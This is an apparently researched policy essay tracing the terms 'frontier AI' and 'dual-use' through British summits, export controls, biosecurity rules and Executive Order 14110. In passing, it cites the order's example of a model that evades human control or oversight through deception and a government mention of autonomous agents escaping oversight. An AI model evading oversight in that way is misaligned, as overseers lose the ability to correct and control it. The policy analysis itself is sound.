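Companies that already lead the field might benefit if regulation made it harder for others to catch up. Anderljung and colleagues warned in their own paper that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that regulators who depended on those companies for expertise might come to favour them.

They answered that the rules should be narrow, with a clear exemption for models below, say, 10^26 FLOP, so that universities and small companies would have nothing to fear. They also argued that fixing problems in the base model would help small firms build products on it with confidence. Much of this is right, and the July commitments were more demanding for the leaders than for their challengers, since a start-up that only caught up with GPT-4 would have fallen outside the scope clause. But the exemption would not protect a small company that wants to compete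 with OpenAI or Google at the top, because it would have to train a model of similar size. It would then need the same licence without the same revenue or experience with regulators.

The concern about expertise is harder to answer. When the Forum began, Confino (2023) described it as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby" in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but its member firms fund it, and its mandates include identifying best practices and sharing information with governments. A regulator with few experts of its own may well adopt those practices as the standard. Even without lobbying, the members would then have had a large part in writing it.

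Anderljung and colleagues recommend detailed input from academics and civil society, powers to act against abuses of market dominance, and regulators designed to resist private influence. Brundage and colleagues expect that some start-ups would drop a product rather than pay for even a basic audit, and suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators be able to grant exemptions quickly.

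## Frontier AI in British policy and at the AI summits

The British government adopted the term "frontier AI" in the second half of 2023 and built its international AI policy around it. In spring 2023, its officials were still using Stanford's term "foundation model". They switched soon after companies and researchers had made "frontier" a policy term, and well before the government was ready to write a law.

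### One team, four names

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Much of its purpose was industrial, because ministers wanted Britain to develop its own expertise in foundation models and wanted public services and businesses to adopt them safely. The word "foundation" suited that purpose because it drew attention to what people could build on the models.

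By September the emphasis had moved to the dangers of AI. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was hiring researchers to test leading models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, saying the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI.

The taskforce kept that name for eight weeks, until Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as its permanent successor on 2 November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The new title dropped "frontier", but the institute was still to test new frontier models before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of human control.

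In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work wouldn't change, but its 2023 remit had included bias, so this could be true only if the institute had been doing little about it. Three days before the renaming, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which British officials thought dealt too weakly with national security.

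### A definition for a summit

A week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that defined the term "for the purposes of the Summit" as very capable general-purpose models that could handle many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the time these were mainly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, though officials allowed that a different technology might replace them. An annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), adds that frontier AI then consisted primarily of foundation models. In British usage, frontier AI was therefore roughly the most capable subset of foundation models, the class that the taskforce had started with.

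The British officials classified models by capability and breadth, and then asked what risks such models might pose. Their definition does not include danger, although most of the discussion paper is about it. Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had included the potential for severe harm in their definition of "frontier". The officials left out AlphaFold and the image generator DALL-E 3 because neither could do enough different things. In July the White House had counted DALL-E 3's weaker predecessor as part of the industry frontier.

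The wording changed slightly for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), frontier AI now meant "models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models. The new definition added "or systems" and dropped "today's".

Dropping "today's" removed an ambiguity. In a paper from October 2023, "today's most advanced models" could mean GPT-4 and its rivals at the time. On that reading, a cheap model that only matched GPT-4 would still count as frontier AI in 2026, and the category would keep growing. Without the word, the standard clearly moves as models improve, which is probably what the officials originally meant.

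Adding "or systems" extended the definition to products built around a model. The discussion paper had described "scaffolds", software that gets a model to plan a task and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. A better scaffold can make the resulting agent more capable without changing the model or using much compute, so a definition limited to models would not cover that improvement.

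### No statute to satisfy

In 2023 a relative definition was good enough because no company's legal duties depended on it. The government had to decide whom to invite and which models to test, and it could settle doubtful cases as it liked. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day, lists Mistral AI and xAI among the companies present. Mistral's only released model had about 7 billion parameters, and xAI had not released one. Neither had matched GPT-4, but it made sense to include them because both were trying to.

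A statute would have needed the kind of exact definition that Anderljung and colleagues had tried to find, without being fully satisfied with the result. For a summit, a definition without figures also had the advantage of not going out of date.

The main weakness of the voluntary arrangement was that developers had no legal duty to comply, rather than that the definition was loose. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. These companies knew that their models were frontier AI, so the loose definition did not explain the delay.

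The term "frontier" also let ministers pursue the summit without reopening their domestic policy. In a white paper of March 2023, they had chosen to rely on existing regulators, each applying common principles in its own field, rather than pass a general AI law like the EU's. The financial regulator would deal with a bank's lending algorithm, and the medicines regulator with software that diagnoses disease. No specific regulator was responsible for a language model that might help somebody make a pathogen. By giving such models their own name and institute, the government could treat them as a special case and leave the rest of its policy alone. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* presented this special treatment as compatible with the wider policy, arguing that the country could seize the opportunities of AI "only by gripping the risks at the frontier".

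### The Bletchley sentence

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on behalf of the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Its scope depends on one sentence, which places "particular safety risks" at the "'frontier' of AI". The sentence defines the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models", that can handle many different tasks, along with "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It ends with the British test of matching or exceeding today's most advanced models.

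"General-purpose" came from the British definition and was also the adjective that EU member states preferred. The phrase "including foundation models" added the term that the European Parliament was still defending in the AI Act negotiations, and that President Biden had used in an executive order two days before the summit. Because "including" makes foundation models an example, governments could sign without agreeing on which of the two terms was proper, and the EU could sign without prejudging its own negotiations. The signatories also noted that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so none had to adopt the vocabulary domestically. Even the scientific report that the summit commissioned, later the International AI Safety Report, uses "general-purpose AI" rather than "frontier AI".

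The words about narrow AI reversed a choice in the discussion paper, which had excluded such systems a week earlier. They allowed governments to discuss specialised biological tools, such as the drug-discovery program that researchers had used to search for poisons. The signatories were "especially concerned" about the risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity. Under this wording, a general-purpose model qualifies on capability alone, but a narrow system must be potentially harmful, which excludes even the strongest chess programs.

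It's unclear how the final comparison applies to narrow systems. A program that designs proteins can't match GPT-4 across a wide variety of tasks, so the comparison makes sense only if it concerns the program's own speciality. Somebody would then have to decide which other models to compare it with. Diplomats could leave that question open because the declaration wasn't binding.

### The Seoul commitments

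At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had accepted. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models and systems, and to publish the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model or system at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

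These thresholds added a test of danger, which the British definition lacked. A company had to assess a model if it was capable enough relative to other models, and had to stop if the risk was severe enough. A model could therefore count as frontier without raising serious concern. But each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could find the same danger and reach different decisions.

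The commitments also included "systems", so they covered an agent as well as the model inside it. This mattered because a company might judge a model safe by itself and then release it inside an agent that could access the internet and run code.

The promises applied only to frontier AI, but IBM and Samsung signed while their own models were well behind the best. Companies in that position took on almost no immediate work, but they accepted rules that would apply if they caught up. This benefited the governments, which got promises from likely future competitors before those companies had much to lose.

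In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons. Asked by Computer Weekly when it would push for mandatory commitments, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Harms already occurring

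On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories objected that the event was closed, that it was about remote existential risks from "frontier" systems, and that the companies building those systems were helping to shape the rules. They said employers were already using algorithms to fire workers, lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police forces were using discredited methods to predict crime. They also objected that the people most affected had little or no part in the summit.

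The government argued that other bodies were already dealing with such harms. The discussion paper describes the summit as focused talks on frontier AI that would complement existing initiatives. In the declaration, the signatories called fairness, bias, privacy and human rights "critically important" before turning to frontier AI, and welcomed work on these issues elsewhere.

The summit's narrow scope was defensible, because a two-day meeting needs a limited agenda and sacking by algorithm doesn't require one of the world's most advanced models. But that defence depended on others dealing properly with the harms the summit left out. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sees many merits in regulating by sector, yet it found that many British regulators lacked the money, powers and expertise to do it, and that concerns about bias, privacy and misinformation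 were still not sufficiently addressed. On that evidence, the unions had the better argument about British policy as a whole. The government's AI Security Institute later moved away from work on bias, which left these harms even more to the same regulators.

A House of Lords committee also thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to a summary of its report by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wanted more attention to near-term risks and also to economic opportunity, which was not the unions' main concern. The committee warned of regulatory capture too. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* describes Hogarth's concern about a conflict of interest when private companies define the frontier. A relative definition makes this conflict worse, because each new release by a leading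 company changes what the term covers.

### British plans in December 2026

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop "the most powerful AI models". Ministers later worked on a bill about public safety and frontier AI. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, confirmed that Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The report listed ten gaps, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Governments had agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to work on thresholds together.

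The committee uses "frontier" in two senses. Its summary says frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it "can serve many purposes", which is true of any general-purpose model. The committee then applies the word to "the most capable" models. Legislators drafting a bill would have to choose one sense, because very few of the many general-purpose models are among the most capable.

Ministers have added newer terms. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which announced the government's plans on 12 October, used "frontier AI" both for a danger and for a tool that was helping to find weaknesses in government computers. It used "autonomous AI agents" and "loss of control", where such systems evade human oversight, to describe the incidents the government wanted to prepare for. The government proposed to deal with some of these risks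 through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

A government amendment to that bill takes another approach, focusing on who depends on a model, much as the term "foundation model" does. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that an AI developer anywhere in the world could become a "critical supplier" if, for instance, a British energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer and require tests. An old model used by a power company could therefore qualify when the best model in the world might not, because no essential service used it.

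Smith opposes the clause, partly because Britain depends on foreign models and regulation may delay them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so one can't have caused the British delays, and the gap between Britain and the EU is fairly small. But the EU only began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, so the figures don't show what a strict British law would do.

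For now, the fear of losing access to frontier models has kept the government from legislating. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 before introducing dedicated legislation. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his worry that Britain might pass such a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, disagrees and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

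## Dual-use: a term from export control and biosecurity

"Dual-use" already had two meanings before anyone applied it to AI models. Export-control officials call an item dual-use if it has both civil and military uses, as a fast computer does. Biosecurity specialists use the term for legitimate research that somebody could misuse, such as a study of how a flu virus becomes able to spread between mammals. Military use and misuse are different things. The exporting country's own armed forces may legitimately depend on the same computers, and a lone criminal could misuse the flu study without any military purpose. People who call AI dual-use often have both meanings in mind.

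### How a control list works

Almost every technology is useful to an army, so governments that restrict dual-use exports have to specify which items they mean. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the Commerce Department described a "high performance computer" as one that had civil and military applications, ran at or above a set speed, and required a licence for export to particular destinations. Practically every computer had both kinds of application, so speed and destination determined which exports were restricted.

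Countries agree on many of the technical limits. From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block each other's sales. CoCom ended in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. A WTO summary describes Wassenaar as a group of 42 states that decides by consensus and whose commitments are politically, not legally, binding. The group keeps one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods and technologies. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that each member decides under its own law whether to grant a licence, and the others can't overrule it.

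The United States includes the items on *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* in its Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations. Entry 4A003 of the *Commerce Control List* (2001), for example, covered digital computers. An exporter compared the machine with the technical limits in the entry and noted the reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear non-proliferation. A chart then showed, for each reason, which countries the exporter needed a licence to ship to. An exporter shipping to one of those countries might still qualify for an exception.

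The regulations measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Under the limits of August 2000, an American company could sell a 30,000-MTOPS computer to a customer in Japan or Brazil without a licence. It needed a licence for China or Russia, where the limit was 28,000, and it had practically no chance of selling to Iraq.

### From 195 to 190,000

The 1990s export limits on computers are the usual cautionary example of writing a number into technology law. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the MTOPS calculation, which adjusts each processor's calculating rate for the length of the numbers it handles, then combines the results. The figure is a theoretical speed, unlike FLOP, which is a total.

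| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users | China, Russia, India and other "tier 3" countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users | Tier 3 |
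| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |

The government raised the limit seven times in eight years, almost a thousandfold in total. The Institute for Law & AI counts six updates and places the 195 limit under the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Commerce Department had dropped that figure two years before Wassenaar existed. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the early ones define a supercomputer for nearly all destinations, while the later ones apply only to countries of concern.

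The increases were also badly spaced. The limits of January 1996 stood for three and a half years, and then the government raised them five times in thirty months. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. All of those would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military users, and many would have exceeded the limit for civilians too. In January 2002 the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly in response to a new Intel chip, because a popular server with 32 of the chips ran at exactly that speed.

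Faster chips explain only part of this increase. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a common estimate at the time, they became about 40 times faster in eight years, not a thousand times. Much of the rest came from combining processors. By 1999 people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set in August 2000. The individual computers needed no licence because each was well below the limit. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build such clusters, although running one was harder than building it.

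The government had also relaxed the limits with little evidence. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) examined the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase. The study had concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997, but it offered no empirical evidence. GAO found that tier 3 countries couldn't readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year, but only 42 in 1997, after the change. So the controls still had some force when the government loosened them in 1996, and clustering made them much weaker over the next few years.

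There was also no single speed at which a computer became dangerous, because the danger depended on what else the buyer had. A 1998 Department of Energy study found that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes now that they had data from that year's nuclear tests. A country new to nuclear weapons could design a crude bomb on personal computers.

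Supporters of MTOPS answered that it gave exporters and officials one scale for every type of computer, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. Their argument had merit, because none of the critics' alternatives solved the clustering problem. In December 2005 the Wassenaar states approved replacing MTOPS with another measure of speed.

A threshold based on total training compute avoids the clustering loophole, because it counts every operation no matter how many machines share the work. Regulators still have to decide how much compute is dangerous.

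### Legitimate research, harmful results

Biologists can't rely on a measure like MTOPS, because the dangerous thing is often a published method. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. They meant no harm, but somebody might try the same method on smallpox.

In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink described the "dual-use dilemma" as the problem that the same work can improve health and help a terrorist. The committee proposed reviewing seven kinds of experiment rather than all biology. These included making a vaccine ineffective, making a pathogen spread more easily and helping it evade detection.

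A US government policy of March 2012 turned this into a procedure for federally funded research. The policy followed a dispute over experiments in which two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. Reviewers first checked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including H5N1, Ebola virus and anthrax. They then checked whether the project could be expected to produce any of seven listed effects, much like those on the Fink committee's list. They classed a project that met both conditions as "dual use research of concern" only if they judged that its results could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat.

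The ferret experiments met both conditions. The policy wouldn't have covered the same work on the original SARS coronavirus, because that virus wasn't among the 15 on its list. With an agent list, a laboratory can tell in advance whether it needs a review, but the list leaves out dangers that nobody foresaw.

A new policy, announced in May 2024, replaced the 15 agents with much broader classes of dangerous pathogens and toxins and listed nine effects. It put research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic in a separate category, under stricter review. On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by seven outcomes without listing any agents, so officials still had to compare each experiment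 with a list of effects.

### How both meanings reached AI

Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors combined the two meanings in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They called AI a dual-use area of technology because people could use it for civilian and military purposes and, more broadly, "toward beneficial and harmful ends". They urged AI researchers to take this seriously when choosing what to work on and what to publish, much as biologists had begun to do. Their examples included automated hacking, fake video and attacks with commercial drones, so they were thinking mostly of misuse rather than exports.

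The connection with biology became more direct in 2022, when researchers published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They had modified a drug-discovery program to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them, and its search for poisons took under six hours.

In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two kinds of AI risk in biology. Language models might help more people carry out attacks that experts could already manage. Biological design tools, trained on data such as protein or gene sequences, might let experts create pathogens worse than any in nature. These tools may be too narrow to fall under legal terms based on "foundation model", and too small to cross a compute threshold.

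Biosecurity oversight begins with a pathogen or toxin in a laboratory, so it wasn't built for either kind of model. The 2024 policy encouraged but didn't require institutions to review work on computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

### Model weights on the control list

American officials first applied export controls to AI by restricting sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, they extended the controls to models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered the weights (parameters) of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private.

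The new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending the weights of such a model to any other country would require a licence unless an exception applied. The main exception was for companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries, if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

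Weights are easy to copy, so the bureau tried to anticipate ways around the rule. If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to train a model of this kind, the resulting weights would come under American jurisdiction too. Fine-tuning or compressing the model wouldn't exempt it from the controls. The bureau also warned cloud companies to ask whether foreign customers training such models planned to export them.

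Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights are freely available to the public. Restricting the export of something anybody can download would be pointless, but the exemption means the entry wasn't a list of dangerous models. If two developers trained equally capable models and one published the weights, only the other would need an export licence.

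The bureau never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091.

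The government returned to controlling hardware, this time accounting for clustering. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. The threshold is a total chip performance equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and data centres linked to work as a unit count together. In 2000, a buyer could have assembled the same number of uncontrolled machines without a licence.

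### What the word excludes

The label "dual-use" tells a company very little if almost any general technology has two uses. Soldiers and builders can both wear work boots, and a language model that corrects spelling in personal letters can also correct it in military orders. In export control, the term excludes items designed only for war, which go on the munitions list, but hardly anything civilian. In biosecurity, it covers much ordinary research on disease, which is why American policy added "of concern".

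Export control law doesn't depend on the term "dual use". The Export Administration Regulations describe it as a common way of referring to the items they cover, but another provision sets their precise scope, which isn't limited to dual-use items. A company looks for its product in the control list and compares it with the technical limits. Boots need no licence for most destinations, even though soldiers can wear them, because no entry describes them.

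The control list determines a company's legal duties, but somebody has to choose what goes on it. The Wassenaar states publish their criteria with their *Control Lists*. A dual-use item should be a major or key element of military capability, and members also consider whether it is available elsewhere, whether they can control its export and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively. These criteria exclude many items that the term "dual-use" would cover. The computer limits of the late 1990s met the criteria less and less well as ordinary parts became an alternative to the listed machines.

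Officials have occasionally tried to regulate the two uses separately. Between 1996 and 2000, the speed limit for computers sold to China without a licence was more than three times as high for civilian users as for military users. Exporters had to decide which kind of customer they had, but GAO found that they often lacked the information to tell. State-owned companies with close ties to the army made the distinction harder. The government dropped the separate limits in August 2000. The 2026 chip rule makes a narrower distinction by exempting systems that recommend products or posts. This exemption may be easier to check because it names a particular function.

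The 2026 rule also shows that a label can matter little once there is a technical limit. Under a presidential order, the bureau now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but a chip's performance still determines whether it needs a licence. A label matters more when legislators or officials define it by the harm they fear, as the Biden administration did with "dual-use foundation model" in 2023, because technical limits then can't fully settle what the label covers.

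## Dual-use foundation models in Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. The order covered subjects from visas to housing discrimination, but its duties for developers of the most powerful models depended on a new term, "dual-use foundation model". Biden's officials combined "dual-use", an adjective from export control and biosecurity, with "foundation model", Stanford's name for models that others build on. Three months earlier, the White House had instead used "frontier" when it announced AI companies' voluntary commitments.

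### The definition

A model must meet all five conditions in section 3(k) of the order to count as a dual-use foundation model (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

The model must be "trained on broad data", and it "generally uses self-supervision". Both phrases come almost word for word from Stanford's definition of a foundation model. Neither Stanford nor the order's drafters specified how broad the data must be.

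The model must also contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", which Stanford's definition does not require. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, takes this to mean at least 10 billion, although "tens" could also mean at least 20 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, meets either threshold. This is the only condition a developer can check by counting, but size is a poor guide to ability. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that better designs and training methods were letting small models match older, larger ones.

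The model must also be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". The word "contexts" suggests a model that is useful in many settings rather than one that can do many tasks, the same confusion as in the EU Council's early drafts. The wording probably made little difference, since few single-task programs would meet the other conditions.

The last condition concerns danger. The model must perform very well at tasks that seriously endanger "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". American law uses the same words to define critical infrastructure, such as power grids, whose loss would be debilitating to the country. The drafters gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

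- It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets.
- It can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as by" introduce the list, so a model could qualify because of a danger not on it. Large-scale persuasion, which Anderljung and colleagues had given as an example in July, isn't listed but might still count.

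The danger condition also covers a model that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, even if it can't perform them yet. Safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities don't exempt a model, so a chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents can still be a dual-use foundation model. Safeguards don't take a model out of the EU's systemic-risk tier either.

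Experts disagreed about whether any model met the danger condition. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee that existing models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks. In July 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. Both statements could be true, because a model can help someone without adding much to what a search engine offers. The definition covers models that lower the barrier "substantially", but doesn't specify what to compare them with.

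### What a company had to report

Biden avoided this problem by tying the reporting duties to numerical thresholds. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Secretary had to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The section didn't require a licence or give the government power to stop a release.

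Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid reporting by changing the number format.

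Owners of computing clusters had a separate reporting requirement. They had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in one data centre and connected, directly or through other machines, by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would need about 29 days. The requirement therefore let the government know who had the equipment to train a reportable model within about a month, whether or not they were training one.

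The reporting thresholds and the definition cover different models. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 operations, and its tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The model would clearly meet the definition, but the company would have nothing to report because it used only about a seventeenth of the threshold amount. A protein model with 3 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^23 operations, would exceed the biological threshold, which applied to "any model" of that kind. But it would be too small to meet the definition, and protein sequences alone are hardly broad data.

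That second result looks like a drafting inconsistency, since section 4.2 begins with potential dual-use foundation models and then sets thresholds that include other models. But it was useful, because definitions based on foundation models miss systems such as narrow biological tools, and the lower threshold would have brought some of these tools to the government's attention.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to notify the government every quarter of training runs or clusters above the thresholds, including any they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer.

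| Trigger | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
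| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

The proposed rule repeated the whole definition from section 3(k), but the duty to notify depended only on compute. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Biden had thus defined a category by danger but asked for reports on future models chosen by compute. Using compute made sense as an early warning, because the government wanted to hear about a training run before anyone could test the model. However, officials had no regular way to learn about a dangerous model below the threshold.

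### Why "dual-use"

There appears to be no public account of who chose the term "dual-use foundation model", but the origin of the thresholds is clearer. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his Senate testimony six weeks before the order, Alstott (2023) suggested stricter security for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and proposed that owners report large computing clusters. But he called the models "frontier models" and never used "dual-use".

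In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had supplied substantial written drafts for the order, particularly section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz, a strong opponent of the order, exaggerated when he claimed that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments before a model's release, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe one, while Biden asked companies for information.

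Cruz also objected to RAND's links with AI companies and their funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) later examined similar ties involving Ben Buchanan, one of Biden's AI advisers. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. These accounts concern influence over policy and don't show that RAND or Buchanan favoured the word "dual-use".

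The best explanation for the term "dual-use" is inferred from the law Biden relied on, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets a president help ensure that American industry can supply the national defence, and demand information from companies. A term that linked civilian models to security suited that law better than "frontier", which by itself only means advanced. It also suited the Bureau of Industry and Security, because JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* notes that the bureau already regulated exports of "dual use goods". However, the act doesn't require an item to be dual-use, so the drafters had no legal need for the word.

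By 2024, "dual-use" was the official term for these models, but people used "frontier" to explain it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, said the proposed rule showed proactive thinking about "the dual-use nature of advanced AI". The headline referred to frontier developers, however, and Kendler also spoke of "the frontier of AI research". The law firm Paul Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* treated "frontier AI" as the colloquial name for the same models.

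The bureau's justification for the rule also changed the emphasis of "dual-use". Section 3(k) uses the term mainly in the biosecurity sense, for a legitimate thing that someone could misuse. The bureau began its explanation in the Federal Register by arguing that the American defence industry would need these models for aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity, so the government had to know who was making them and whether they were reliable. This is the export-control sense, in which military use is legitimate and even desirable. The bureau discussed weapons and misuse by adversaries later.

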